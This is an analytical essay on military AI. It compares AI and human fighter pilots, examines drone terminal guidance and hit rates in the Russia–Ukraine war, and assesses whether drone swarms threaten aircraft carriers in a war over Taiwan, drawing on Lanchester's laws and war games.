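Most air combat now takes place beyond visual range, between aircraft that detect each other with sensors and fire long-range missiles. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) traced this change to the Vietnam War but found that machine-learning researchers still mostly studied dogfights.

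Fast reactions matter much less at long range. Suppose a fighter fires at an opponent 100 kilometres away, the missile averages 1,000 metres per second, and the opponent flies towards it at 300. The missile takes 77 seconds to arrive. A 0.3-second advantage in reaction time is about a fifth of the time available in the head-on gun attack, but less than half a percent of 77 seconds. AI could still outperform a person at long range by tracking dozens of aircraft at once or calculating the best moment to fire and turn away. Kendall expected it to, because pilots in a complex fight get more information than they can handle. But dogfight wins are poor evidence that AI would be better at long range, since they come from a different skill.

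Long-range combat also depends on knowledge that flying skill can't provide. In May 2025 Pakistani fighters shot down at least one Indian Rafale with a Chinese-made PL-15 missile. Indian and Pakistani officials later told Reuters that the Indian pilots had believed they were out of range, because India put the missile's reach at about 150 kilometres. The missile hit from about 200 kilometres away. An AI pilot relying on India's estimate would have made the same mistake.

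Identifying an aircraft can be harder than hitting it. In 1994, two American F-15 pilots flew past two US Army Black Hawks over northern Iraq in clear weather, mistook them for Iraqi helicopters and shot them down, killing all 26 people aboard. An image-recognition program might have identified them correctly, so identification may become a strength of AI. But in combat tests so far, the AI has been told which aircraft was the enemy.

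Jamming makes both tasks harder. Search notes that warning receivers can report threats that aren't there, that radars can misjudge range and speed, and that an aircraft without satellite navigation can drift off its estimated position by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. DARPA's current programme, Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements, is meant to prepare AI for these conditions and for fights between groups of aircraft, but DARPA admitted in July 2026 that "many hard questions remain" about combat AI in both. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *STR moves forward on DARPA AIR job to develop artificial intelligence* (2025) reports that one contractor will work on the programme through 2028. Academic research has a similar gap, as one-on-one fights still dominate reinforcement learning for long-range combat, according to *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial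 Combat Agents* (2026).

An AI-flown jet also needs fuel, missiles, maintenance and somewhere to land. On the morning of June 5, 1967, Israel destroyed about 300 Egyptian aircraft, nearly all of them on the ground, where better pilots would have made no difference. If an enemy missile destroys a tanker or a runway, the fighters that rely on it are out of action whether people or software fly them.

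### What air forces are buying

The US Air Force is buying uncrewed jets, or collaborative combat aircraft (CCA), to fly with its crewed fighters. Kendall said the X-62A's success helped persuade him to go ahead with the jets, although he expected them to fight mostly at long range. In 2026 the Air Force awarded production contracts and separately bought the software that flies the aircraft, according to its *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. Anduril's version had reportedly switched between two companies' software in flight that February. The Air Force calls the jets "semi-autonomous" and plans to buy more than 150 by the end of the decade. In 2024 it planned an eventual fleet of more than 1,000, according to KSL's *An AI-controlled fighter jet took the Air Force leader*.

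A test in Australia in December 2025 shows how such a team can divide the work. Boeing's uncrewed MQ-28 got into position and destroyed a jet-powered target drone with a long-range missile. A crewed F/A-18F fighter shared its tracking data, and an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft authorised the shot. People still helped find the target and made the decision to fire.

In 2020, the manager of DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials wanted a similar division, with AI handling the dogfight while the pilot aboard supervised several aircraft. A pilot's job has at least two parts, flying the aircraft and running the battle. At close range, AI can now do the first about as well as an experienced pilot. It may already do it better, because the last published comparison dates from 2024. Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* describes mock dogfights by AI as routine by September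 2026. Allison and Schmidt's claim is therefore plausible for a duel between two aircraft within sight of each other. Nobody has published a test in which AI beat crewed fighters in a long-range battle between groups of aircraft, with jamming and an enemy who hides.

Even an AI pilot with only modest skill could matter a great deal in a long war, because an air force can copy it into every new aircraft. By 1944 Japan was still building thousands of aircraft but had lost most of its experienced carrier pilots, and American pilots shot down many of their hastily trained replacements. With AI pilots, an air force's strength would depend more on how many aircraft it could build, arm and keep supplied.

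As with other military AI, a rival could copy the software more easily than the aircraft. A four-person firm competed in the AlphaDogfight Trials, and a team from MIT and the Air Force later took a new kind of program from training to live flight within six months. According to Search, putting such programs into a real fighter took DARPA years, tens of millions of dollars and hundreds of specialists. If one country had the best AI pilot, a rival would probably soon have a good one too, and the leading country's air force would still need enough missiles, tankers and surviving runways to use its own.

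## Drones and autonomy in the Ukraine war

AI pilots have fought mostly mock battles, but Russia and Ukraine have used millions of cheap uncrewed weapons against each other. Their war has produced the largest body of combat evidence about such weapons. Most of that evidence is about remote control, because drones changed the fighting before AI became common in them.

### From remote control to terminal guidance

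The typical weapon is a first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter that carries explosives. Its camera sends video by radio to goggles worn by a pilot several kilometres away, who sends commands back the same way. The pilot flies the drone to an area where a reconnaissance drone has spotted a target, finds the target on his own video feed and steers into it. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a 2025 report based on dozens of interviews with officials and manufacturers, describes signal delays of two to three seconds. A truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels more than 20 metres in that time.

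A jammer broadcasts noise on the drone's frequencies, so the drone can't pick out the pilot's commands or the pilot loses the picture. Portable jammers protect a radius of about 200 to 300 metres. They need little power because they are much closer to the drone than the pilot is, and a radio signal weakens with the square of the distance. If the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone and the jammer is 200 metres from it, the pilot is 50 times farther away, so a jammer as powerful as the pilot's transmitter reaches the drone 2,500 times as strongly. Hills can also block the pilot's signal as the drone descends. The link therefore tends to fail in the last few seconds before the drone reaches its target.

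Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone over this last stretch without a link. The pilot finds the target from outside the jammer's range and flips a switch to hand control to the software. CSIS watched a demonstration of a module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, a camera and small computer that together cost $50 to $100. One algorithm tracks the target from frame to frame, another flies the drone, and a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline. Holding a straight course would not be enough, because a drone flying at 25 metres per second needs 12 seconds to cross 300 metres, and the truck moves more than 130 metres in that time.

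The software can be very simple. The operator of Russia's Molniya, a foam-and-plywood plane that originally cost about $300, chooses a target, and the software locks on and follows it as a moving patch that contrasts with the background. The software does not classify the target, according to Bondar (2026) in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*.

Camera-based navigation helps drones find their way on longer flights when satellite navigation is jammed. The drone's computer works out its position by matching roads, rivers and terrain against stored satellite images, Ukraine's defence ministry told Euromaidan Press. Ukrainian long-range drones need this to cross a belt of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the Russian border. People still plan the routes, which can have more than 1,000 waypoints. When CSIS wrote its report, operators also mostly steered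 the Lyutyi drone by hand on its final approach. The Lyutyi has reportedly carried out up to 80% of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries.

### Hit rates

The best published figures on terminal guidance come from CSIS's interviews. Shashank Joshi, defence editor of The Economist, gave a second set to ChinaTalk host Schneider after talking to Ukrainian operators and the systems' manufacturers. The last column shows the average number of drones per hit (one divided by the hit rate).

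| Who or what guides the drone at the end | Hit rate, CSIS | Hit rate, Joshi | Drones per hit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average pilot | 10–20% | 15–20% | 5 to 10 |
| Highly skilled pilot | 30–50% | 70–75% | 1.3 to 3.3 |
| Software | 70–80% | Over 80% | 1.4 or fewer |

At a hit rate of 15%, a unit needs 6.7 drones per hit on average, and at 75% it needs 1.3. This roughly matches what CSIS heard from the front, where units used eight or nine drones per target without guidance and one or two with it. A unit that wants a 90% chance of at least one hit has to send 15 drones at the lower rate and two at the higher one. If a drone costs $500 and the module adds $100, guidance cuts the average cost of a hit from about $3,300 to $800.

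These rates come from people who make or use the equipment, not from controlled trials, and they may not compare like with like. A pilot can use the software only after finding a target, so the higher rate may leave out drones that crashed on the way, while the lower one probably includes them. A hit also doesn't always destroy the target, because the software can usually reach a tank but not its weakest point. Still, the effect would be large even if the reported rates were considerably exaggerated. If the true rate with guidance were only 45%, a unit would need a third as many drones per hit as at 15%.

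CSIS and Joshi disagree most about how much the software helps skilled pilots. If Joshi is right, it adds little to an elite pilot's performance and mainly lets an ordinary soldier match that pilot after about 30 minutes of training. That matters a great deal to Ukraine's army, which is short of people.

### How much of the effect is due to AI

According to the Australian Army Research Centre, seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year in 2022, and by 2025 more than 500 were making 4.5 million FPV drones. In July 2026 President Zelensky put production at 10 million drones a year, with a target of 20 million (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026, *Zelensky Says Ukraine Produces 10 Million Drones a Year*). His figure is hard to reconcile with an estimate in an essay for the Hoover Institution that Ukraine uses 9,000 drones a day, or about 3.3 million a year, though he may have been describing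 production capacity. Putin has said that Russia made more than 1.5 million drones in 2024. Both leaders' figures are claims by parties to the war.

*Ukraine's drones have inflicted over 300,000 russian casualties* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) reports that drones killed or wounded 302,000 Russian troops between January 1 and October 25, 2026. The ministry says that units record every hit on video and that a government agency checks it. Units earn points for verified hits and can exchange the points for more drones, which gives them a reason to film their hits but also to claim doubtful ones.

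Estimates of the share of casualties caused by drones are more consistent. The Kyiv Independent puts it at about 80%, as does the military analyst Rob Lee in ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's drone war*. *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes* (Thomas, 2026) reports a figure of 95% from the former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov, who ran much of Ukraine's drone programme, but this is the share of battlefield strikes rather than casualties.

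AI can explain very little of how drones came to dominate the war. The Reset's *Drone Wars* says that artillery caused 90% of casualties in the summer of 2023 and that drones caused 70 to 80% eighteen months later. In 2024, during this shift, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about half a percent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. Even if soldiers added AI modules to many more, pilots still steered most of the drones that overtook artillery all the way to their targets. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* found that both sides were still using limited machine learning for tasks such as navigation and homing.

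AI has since become more common. Bondar found that every mass-produced version of the Molniya now has machine-vision homing, and that Russia reportedly launched about 2,200 of one model in September 2025, compared with 400 of the much more expensive Lancet. Russia has probably also used a fully autonomous weapon, the V2U. Ukrainian engineers who examined captured V2Us found a computer powerful enough to recognise targets, but no parts that would let an operator control the drones. The drones appeared to choose their own targets and to keep together by recognising markings on one another. Russia has kept using them despite civilian casualties.

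Bondar found no evidence that Russia had fielded the larger coordinated swarms that one of its manufacturers had promoted since 2021. Horowitz suggested to Schneider that armies might not want them, because drones that coordinate by radio give the enemy a signal to jam, the problem autonomy was meant to solve. He expects large numbers of cheap, accurate weapons that work separately, which he calls "precise mass".

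### Ships and ground robots

Ukraine's clearest success with uncrewed weapons came at sea and relied little on AI. Scharre writes that drone boats and anti-ship missiles sank 13 Russian ships in the first two years of the war and damaged dozens more. Operators steered the boats by satellite link, and a $300,000 boat could cripple a warship worth hundreds of millions. Missiles sank some of the ships, including the fleet's flagship, the *Moskva*, in April 2022. Russia moved most of its fleet away from Sevastopol, and Ukraine reopened a shipping route for its grain. Russia could no longer control the western Black Sea, but it kept Crimea and went on fighting.

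On land, Ukraine made its first attack without infantry in December 2024 near Lyptsi, a village north of Kharkiv. According to CSIS, dozens of ground robots and FPV drones cleared mines and destroyed Russian positions, and the surviving robots drove back. People controlled all the robots and drones remotely. In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade said that drones and ground robots had taken a position and forced Russian soldiers to surrender, again without infantry. Russia uses ground robots too, and Ukraine's defence ministry says that Ukrainian drones hit more than 3,000 of them in the first ten months of 2026. Fedorov wants an "Army of Robots", but infantry still hold almost all of the front.

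### Revolution or stalemate

Eric Schmidt argued in 2023 that drones would decide how future wars are fought. In October 2024 he told a conference in Saudi Arabia that the United States should give away its stored tanks and buy drones instead. His company Swift Beat has since agreed to make drones for Ukraine, so he now has a financial interest in the claim. Andriy Zagorodnyuk, a former Ukrainian defence minister with much closer experience of the war, argues in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Zagorodnyuk, 2026) that Ukraine is driving a change in military doctrine.

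Stephen Biddle, whose theory holds that skilled armies can survive very lethal weapons, argued the opposite in his 2023 essay "Back in the Trenches". A short version, *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (Military Times, 2023), compares losses with those of earlier wars. Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of their original tanks in a year and a half, but Germany lost 113% of its tanks in 1943 alone, counting replacements, and few people concluded that the tank was obsolete. Ukrainian artillery, using drones to find targets, caused about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with three in the Second World War and two in the First. Biddle saw this increase as continuing a long trend.

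Biddle also pointed out that the same weapons had produced very different results. His full essay, which Vandenbroeck reposted as *The Ukraine Trenches*, contrasts Russia's ten-month fight for Bakhmut with Ukraine's September 2022 offensive near Kharkiv, which quickly retook 2,300 square miles of thinly defended territory. If drones and precision weapons had made attacks impossible, the Kharkiv offensive should have failed. His 2024 essay, *How Russia Stopped Ukraine's Momentum*, attributes the failure of Ukraine's 2023 counteroffensive largely to deep, well-prepared Russian defences.

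Biddle's casualty figures date from before drones overtook artillery, so they can't show what happened afterwards. Dispersion now gives soldiers much less protection than it did in 2023. Biddle argued that spreading out would protect them because a $100,000 guided shell is too expensive to fire at two men in a foxhole. A $500 drone is cheap enough to use against them, even if it takes seven drones to hit them, and terminal guidance makes the attack cheaper still.

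Drones have made killing more efficient, but they have not restored movement to the front. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Russia's War of Self-Destruction* (2026) cites an average Russian advance of 15 to 70 metres a day, or about 5 to 26 kilometres a year, and says that Russia has captured only 1.5% of Ukraine since 2024. An essay in War on the Rocks compares drones to the machine guns, artillery and tanks of the First World War, which also failed to break the deadlock at first. Other writers in War on the Rocks revised some of their earlier views and concluded that the innovation is real but not necessarily a revolution.

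Ukrainian practice also doesn't fully support the claim that drones can replace tanks and artillery. The head of a Ukrainian drone manufacturers' association told CSIS that small drones wear down the defences around an important target so that artillery can deliver the decisive blow. Ukraine has relied on drones partly because it lacked shells and infantry. Drones have helped it stop a larger army, but Ukraine has not been able to force Russia out.

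### Why neither side kept its lead

The United States gave Ukraine HIMARS, a launcher for satellite-guided rockets, in June 2022. By August 2023, Biddle wrote, Russian forces were routinely jamming the satellite signals and had made the rockets much less accurate. Ukraine also jams Russian guided bombs, but they became significantly more accurate in 2026 after Russia improved their satellite guidance, according to Militarnyi's *Russian Guided Bombs Became Significantly More Accurate Despite Ukrainian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* (2026).

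Control by fibre-optic cable spread even faster. As it flies, the drone unwinds a thin cable that carries video and commands, so jammers can't break the link. Ukrainian forces recovered a Russian drone of this kind in March 2024, and Russia used them heavily in the fighting for its Kursk region later that year. Russia was ahead for about a year, but by early 2025 Ukrainian companies were making their own. The cable adds weight and leaves less room for explosives. Both armies began hanging nets over supply roads to catch drones they couldn't jam.

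Both sides have adapted again by building interceptor drones, which destroy other drones in flight. *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026) describes how Russia escalated its attacks with conventional and jet-powered drones during 2026 while Ukraine developed interceptors. In September, Ukraine's reported success rate against the jet-powered drones reached 55%. Zelensky said Russian documents showed plans to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027, according to *Ukraine's jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (Zoria, 2026).

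Each side can easily copy the other's drones because any failed attack can leave one in enemy hands. CSIS found that either side could reproduce the other's hardware within weeks. It expected encrypted software to protect Ukraine's lead in guidance for longer, but Russia did not need to steal Ukrainian software because both countries build on freely available AI models and ordinary commercial electronics. Despite sanctions, more than half of the 705 AI-related components Bondar identified in Russian drones came from US-based companies. Russia's private drone schools also help spread new techniques by updating their courses as soon as equipment changes.

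The advantage has moved back and forth between Russia and Ukraine. Russian drones began hitting so many vehicles on Ukrainian supply roads that the Institute for the Study of War's *Russian drone innovations are likely achieving effects of battlefield air interdiction* compared the results to those of an air campaign, although drones can't carry enough explosive to destroy a bridge. *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot* (Kofman, Massicot and Evans, 2026) argues that Ukraine's drones had shifted the war's momentum by July 2026. Yet in May a Ukrainian corps near Pokrovsk had reported that Russia was ahead in infantry and drones there. Meduza's *Panic in the rear* (2026) expected Moscow to try to copy Ukraine's newer Hornet-class drones. *Drones and the changing character of war* describes such contests as a "Red Queen effect", in which each side has to keep adapting just to hold its position.

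### A war between less equal sides

Russia and Ukraine might be unusually well matched. Justin Bronk, a specialist in air power, argued in Foreign Affairs that small drones have been so effective partly because neither side controls the air or can manoeuvre with large armoured forces. An air force that controlled the sky could attack drone factories, depots and pilots. Drones might then matter less, or the side with air superiority might use its own drones almost unopposed.

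Azerbaijan came closer to the second of these in 2020. It used Turkish Bayraktar TB2 drones and Israeli attack drones against Armenian forces whose air defences were old and whose equipment was poorly hidden, and won the war over Nagorno-Karabakh in 44 days. Its infantry still had to take the key town of Shusha on foot. Ukraine used the same TB2s successfully in the first weeks of the Russian invasion, but within months Russian air defences had largely driven them from the front.

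A short war would also leave less time for copying than the war in Ukraine, which has lasted long enough for each side to respond to the other's inventions. Suppose two armies each launch 9,000 attack drones a day, and only one army's drones have terminal guidance. If 75% of the guided drones hit their targets and 15% of the others do, the first army scores 6,750 hits a day and the second 1,350. The gap would shrink as soldiers hid and targets became scarce, but the second army could lose much of its equipment before its engineers had a working copy of the guidance system.

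China is unlikely to be surprised in that way, because its companies dominate the market for small drones and supply many of the parts both armies use. A country that buys few drones and has little practice jamming them would be more exposed, even if it had better AI.

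## Aircraft carriers and drone swarms in a war over Taiwan

Allison and Schmidt asked whether swarms of AI-controlled drones, at a thousandth of the cost of aircraft carriers, would make the ships obsolete. The question matters most in a war over Taiwan, because the United States would probably send carriers to defend the island and China has spent decades preparing to sink them. Their essay for the Belfer Center offered one precedent, the 2019 attack in which drones and cruise missiles halved Saudi Arabia's oil output. That attack hit stationary oil facilities, so it is a poor guide to how drones would perform against moving ships.

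The newest American carrier, the *Gerald R. Ford*, cost about $13 billion. A thousandth of that, $13 million, would buy 26,000 of Ukraine's $500 drones, but none of them could reach a ship far out at sea. It could instead buy about 370 long-range drones like the Iranian-designed Shahed, at roughly $35,000 each. These can fly more than 1,000 kilometres, but at 180 kilometres an hour they would take five and a half hours to cover that distance. By then a carrier moving at 30 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 300,000 square kilometres, 500 times the area it could reach during the 15-minute flight of a DF-26 missile.

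A swarm might manage to search that circle. If the 370 drones spread out across its width, they would be less than two kilometres apart, so some would probably pass close to the carrier. They would then have to recognise it, call the others by radio and gather before attacking, because escorts could easily shoot down drones that arrived a few at a time. Better AI would help with all of this. But each drone carries only about 50 kilograms of explosive, and carriers are hard to sink. In 1967 several large bombs exploded on the deck of the carrier *Forrestal* and the fire killed 134 men. The ship survived but was out of action for months, which might be enough for an attacker.

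### RAND's case for numbers

Burdette and colleagues at RAND make a more general argument for swarms. Their January 2026 report examines four contests that AI could change: quantity against quality, hiding against finding, central against local command, and attack against defence in cyberspace. They think AI favours quantity over quality.

Western air forces have long paid more for better aircraft. According to CSIS's *Updating Augustine's Law*, the Pentagon official Norman Augustine found in 1979 that the price of a new fighter had risen about tenfold every 20 years since 1910. He joked that by 2054 the whole defence budget would buy one aircraft. AI could break this pattern because a robotic fighter needs no cockpit, ejection seat or life support. It also needs no training flights, so an air force could store it for years like a missile. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever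 Has the Most Expendable Robots* cites a RAND estimate that a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone, would cost 4.7 times less than China's crewed J-20.

To work out how many cheap aircraft can beat a few good ones, RAND used Lanchester's square law, named after the British engineer Frederick Lanchester. Suppose that A jets fight B drones, each jet destroys *a* drones a minute, and each drone destroys *b* jets a minute. The drones' numbers then fall at the rate *a*A and the jets' at the rate *b*B. As MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, shows, dividing one rate by the other and integrating gives a quantity that stays the same throughout the battle:

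*a*A² − *b*B² = constant

If this quantity is positive at the start, the jets win, and if it is negative, the drones win. Each side's strength is therefore the quality of its units times the square of their number. The number is squared because a larger force has more weapons firing and also gives the enemy more targets to destroy.

In RAND's example, 300 jets fight 950 drones, and each jet is nine times as lethal as a drone. A side's strength is its lethality multiplied by the square of its numbers. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left, the square root of the difference. If a drone destroys 0.01 jets a minute and a jet destroys 0.09 drones, then in the first minute the jets destroy 27 drones, or 2.8% of them, while the drones destroy 9.5 jets, or 3.2%. Because the jets lose a larger share of their force from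 the start, their position gets steadily worse.

At RAND's prices, the 950 drones cost about as much as 202 J-20s, or 4.7 drones per jet. A country could therefore have the larger force, win the battle and still spend less. If both sides spend the same amount, the drones win under the square law unless a jet is more than about 22 (4.7²) times as lethal as a drone.

The figure of nine comes from the Second World War. According to RAND, Germany's Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, was about nine times as lethal as the American P-51D, so three times as many P-51Ds would have been enough to beat it. RAND suggests that no side can expect a much greater advantage in quality over a sophisticated opponent. That may be right, but the American F-15 has shot down more than 100 aircraft without a confirmed loss in air combat, mostly against weaker air forces. A country with far better AI might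 also gain a larger advantage than any in the historical record.

### When numbers count for less

Under Lanchester's linear law, a force's strength is the quality of its units times their number, rather than the square of their number. The jets would have a strength of 9 × 300, or 2,700, against the drones' 950, and would win easily. The jets would also win under the square law if the drones arrived in two equal waves, because splitting the drones this way would halve their total strength.

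| How they fight | Jets' strength | Drones' strength | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All at once, square law | 810,000 | 902,500 | Drones win with 304 left |
| Two waves of 475 drones, square law | 810,000 | 451,250 | Jets win with 200 left |
| Linear law | 2,700 | 950 | Jets win with 194 left |

The square law applies when everyone can aim at any enemy and switch to a new target after destroying one. The linear law describes a series of one-on-one duels, according to *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019). It also describes firing blindly into an area where the enemy is hiding. MacKay adds a case similar to RAND's example, in which a few excellent units face a crowd of weaker ones. The crowd may be unable to use all its weapons at once, so at least the early part of the battle may follow the linear law.

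A battle over the Taiwan Strait could follow either the square law or the linear law. Data links and long-range missiles would let many aircraft fire at the same target, which favours the square law. Stealth favours the linear law, because drones can't aim at jets their sensors don't detect. RAND also expects AI to help forces hide, which would move battles towards the linear law and weaken RAND's argument for numbers.

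MacKay reports that the square law fits data from the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes badly, and that one analysis of many battles suggests raising numbers to the power of about 0.7 instead of 2. With that exponent, the 300 jets would win comfortably. MacKay thinks such formulas are of little use for predicting a particular battle, so RAND's calculation is better evidence that its result is possible than that it is likely.

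The range of weapons can matter more than their number. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes a simulation of one swarm defending against another. When the range of the defenders' weapons fell below a critical value, the attackers were as effective as a swarm 10 to 100 times larger. The result applies only to that scenario, but it shows how a drone that is slightly too cheap could be almost useless.

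### The width of the Pacific

Taiwan is about 160 kilometres from mainland China and 8,000 from Honolulu. A drone built to cross the Pacific needs more fuel and a larger airframe to carry it, and may also need a better radar and an engine that can survive several flights, all of which raise its price. If jets are nine times as lethal as drones, a jet must cost at least three times as much as a drone for equal spending on drones to win under the square law, and at least nine times as much under the linear law. RAND's ratio of 4.7 falls between these thresholds, so RAND's conclusion depends on which law applies and on keeping the drone cheap.

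The distance to each side's bases also matters. If the United States flew the 950 drones at 800 kilometres an hour from Guam, about 2,800 kilometres from Taiwan, each would spend seven hours travelling, one hour over the strait and four on the ground. Only one in twelve, or about 79, would be over the strait at any moment. If China's 300 jets flew from bases 200 kilometres away and also spent one hour over the strait and four on the ground, about 55 would be there. Under the square law, the jets would then have a strength of roughly 27,000, against 6,000 for the drones. The United States could send all its drones at once, but it would then have none over the strait for most of the day.

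Closer bases would help, but they would also be easier for China to hit. *No Dominant Strategy*, from the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments in Washington, models this problem for uncrewed combat aircraft in the 2030s, comparing 15 ways of spreading them across 25 possible sites. An essay in War on the Rocks proposes that bombers or other large aircraft carry uncrewed vehicles most of the way and release them in the air, after which the vehicles would fire their own missiles. That would solve the range problem, but the force would again depend on a small number of expensive aircraft.

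It is also unclear whether drones for such a war should be expendable. An earlier RAND study found that reusable drones cost much less than expendable ones if each flew more than a few missions. Expendable drones made sense if losses stayed high for a long time or recovery was expensive, and a war over Taiwan might meet both conditions.

China would be fighting near its own coast, so distance would be much less of a problem for it. If cheap drones favour the side that has more of them over the strait, geography gives China the advantage, regardless of which country has the better AI.

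### Missiles, sensors and swarms

People who call carriers obsolete often combine the threat from autonomous swarms with the threat from long-range missiles guided by satellites and radars, which China had well before the current generation of AI. *Offset X Evolved* (2025), published by the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), argues that "you cannot hide aircraft carriers, runways or hangars". Schmidt founded SCSP, so this is not an independent opinion. But carriers can move, which makes them harder to hit than the air bases that would share their work.

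The PLA's aim of paralysing an enemy's networks also threatens warships. *America's hard power* (2025), a commentary in The Japan Times, points out that a destroyer that can't receive orders or fuel is useless even if nothing has hit it. China could do this without a swarm, though AI would help it find the targets, as it would with the carrier strike and the kill web.

Drones may be most dangerous to a carrier when they accompany missiles. *Drones and the changing character of war* uses Lanchester's laws and the salvo equations of Wayne Hughes, a US naval officer. In the simplest salvo equation, the number of hits is the number of accurate missiles minus the number that the defenders shoot down. If a carrier's escorts can shoot down 100 incoming weapons, they can stop an attack of 80 missiles. But if 80 decoy drones arrive with the missiles and the escorts can't tell them apart, the escorts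 shoot down 100 of the 160 at random, and about 30 missiles get through.

At $35,000 each, the decoys would cost $2.8 million, a tiny fraction of the price of a carrier. But radar can easily distinguish a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour from a missile flying five times as fast. Convincing decoys would have to be faster and therefore more expensive. The defenders can also use guns, jammers and cheaper interceptors against the drones and save their best missiles.

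From late 2023 the Houthis in Yemen launched hundreds of drones and missiles at ships in and around the Red Sea, but by the ceasefire of May 2025 they had not hit an American carrier. In April 2025 the carrier *Harry S. Truman* lost a fighter overboard, reportedly while turning hard to avoid an attack. The Houthis' failure is evidence against the idea that cheap drones alone have already made carriers obsolete. It is weak evidence of how a Chinese attack would go, because China has far more missiles and much better sensors.

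### What the war games found

*The First Battle of the Next War* (Cancian et al., 2023) reports on the best-known public war game about Taiwan, which CSIS ran 24 times. The game simulated a Chinese invasion in 2026. Combat results followed fixed rules, some based on weapons data and others on past landings such as Normandy and Okinawa. Three games used the scenario the team considered most likely, and the other 21 changed its assumptions. Vermilion China's *CSIS Wargame Analysis* notes that one assumption was generous to China: that its landing forces would be as competent as American ones were late in the Second World War.

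In most games the United States, Taiwan and Japan stopped the invasion, but the United States typically lost two carriers and 10 to 20 other large warships. Naval News' *CSIS Wargame* reports that China lost 90% of its amphibious fleet and 52 major surface warships. Some carriers were lost because of where they started the game. In one game, players lost a carrier on their first turn because the starting set-up put it within reach, according to Army Times' *In think tank's Taiwan war game, US beats China at high cost* (2022). Cancian and colleagues advise against sending ships forward in a crisis because ships meant to deter an attack also make tempting targets.

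CNAS held a smaller game in 2022, set in 2027, in which neither side won quickly and China exploded a nuclear weapon near Hawaii as a warning. Cancian and Heginbotham's *Lights Out?* presents a later game about a blockade, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Wargame Assessed USAF Force Mixes for a China Fight* describes another about the design of the US Air Force.

| Game | Set-up | Main result |
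| --- | --- | --- |
| CSIS, invasion | 24 games; Taiwan resists, and the US usually joins in | Invasion usually fails; US typically loses two carriers |
| CNAS, invasion | One scenario, set in 2027 | No quick victory; nuclear escalation |
| CSIS, blockade | 26 games with different levels of escalation | A blockade is hard to contain and could become a large war |
| Mitchell Institute, invasion | Three moves, two versions of the US Air Force | All players preferred more bombers and uncrewed jets, and fewer fighters |

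None of these games compared a side with better AI to one with worse AI. The summary and recommendations of the CSIS invasion game do not mention AI. The Mitchell Institute's game included uncrewed jets, but the force that players preferred also had more bombers and radar aircraft and a new crewed fighter, so their choice doesn't show how useful the uncrewed jets were on their own. The institute also belongs to an association that promotes air power.

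In the CSIS war games, conventional weapons were enough to sink two carriers, so carriers near China are vulnerable even without AI. The American side usually won anyway, because submarines and bombers with long-range missiles destroyed the Chinese landing fleet. Air bases were also vulnerable, since 90% of aircraft losses happened on the ground.

If cheap weapons make large ships obsolete, an invasion fleet could suffer more than American carriers. The United States can keep its carriers far away, but China has to bring its troopships to Taiwan's beaches, where even short-range drones could reach them. In 2024 Admiral Samuel Paparo, the US commander in the region, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" that would delay an invasion for a month. *The Art of Swarming* (2026), by Benjamin Jensen of CSIS, argues that swarms can also restore the attacker's advantage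 if a force has a clear plan for using them. China might use swarms to wear down Taiwan's defences before the invasion fleet arrives.

### Drones promised and drones delivered

The Pentagon planned to supply such drones through Replicator, a programme that Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. It aimed to field "multiple thousands" of autonomous systems within two years. *Pentagon's 'Replicator' gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) warned of immense technological and personnel challenges. *Opposing Data Centers*, an essay in favour of building American data centres, says the programme had produced only hundreds by mid-2025.

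The targets have since grown. In November 2025 Army Secretary Dan Driscoll told Reuters that the army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and aimed to buy at least a million within two or three years. The Pentagon's "drone dominance" programme aims for hundreds of thousands of small attack drones by 2027. Most of these would be useful in a war over Taiwan only if they were already on the island or nearby. Live in the Future reports a 2027 procurement request of $996.5 million for uncrewed jets, which have more range. Even the Air Force's eventual fleet of about 1,000 would be only slightly larger than the force in RAND's example.

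No reliable public figure exists for China's military drone production. Driscoll put Russia's and Ukraine's output at about four million drones a year each, and thought China could probably make more than twice that number. Allison and Schmidt put the Chinese company DJI's share of the world commercial drone market at 70% in 2020. Commercial factories could not switch to long-range naval drones immediately, but they already make motors, cameras and batteries in enormous numbers.

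In a short war, the drones already in place would matter more than factories. Cancian and colleagues warn that China could cut Taiwan off for weeks or months, so the island must start the war with everything it needs. Ukraine reportedly used 9,000 drones a day, and three weeks of fighting at that rate would take 189,000. In 2025 Taiwan planned to buy nearly 50,000 by the end of 2027, enough for less than six days at the same rate. They might last much longer if Taiwan used them only against landing craft.

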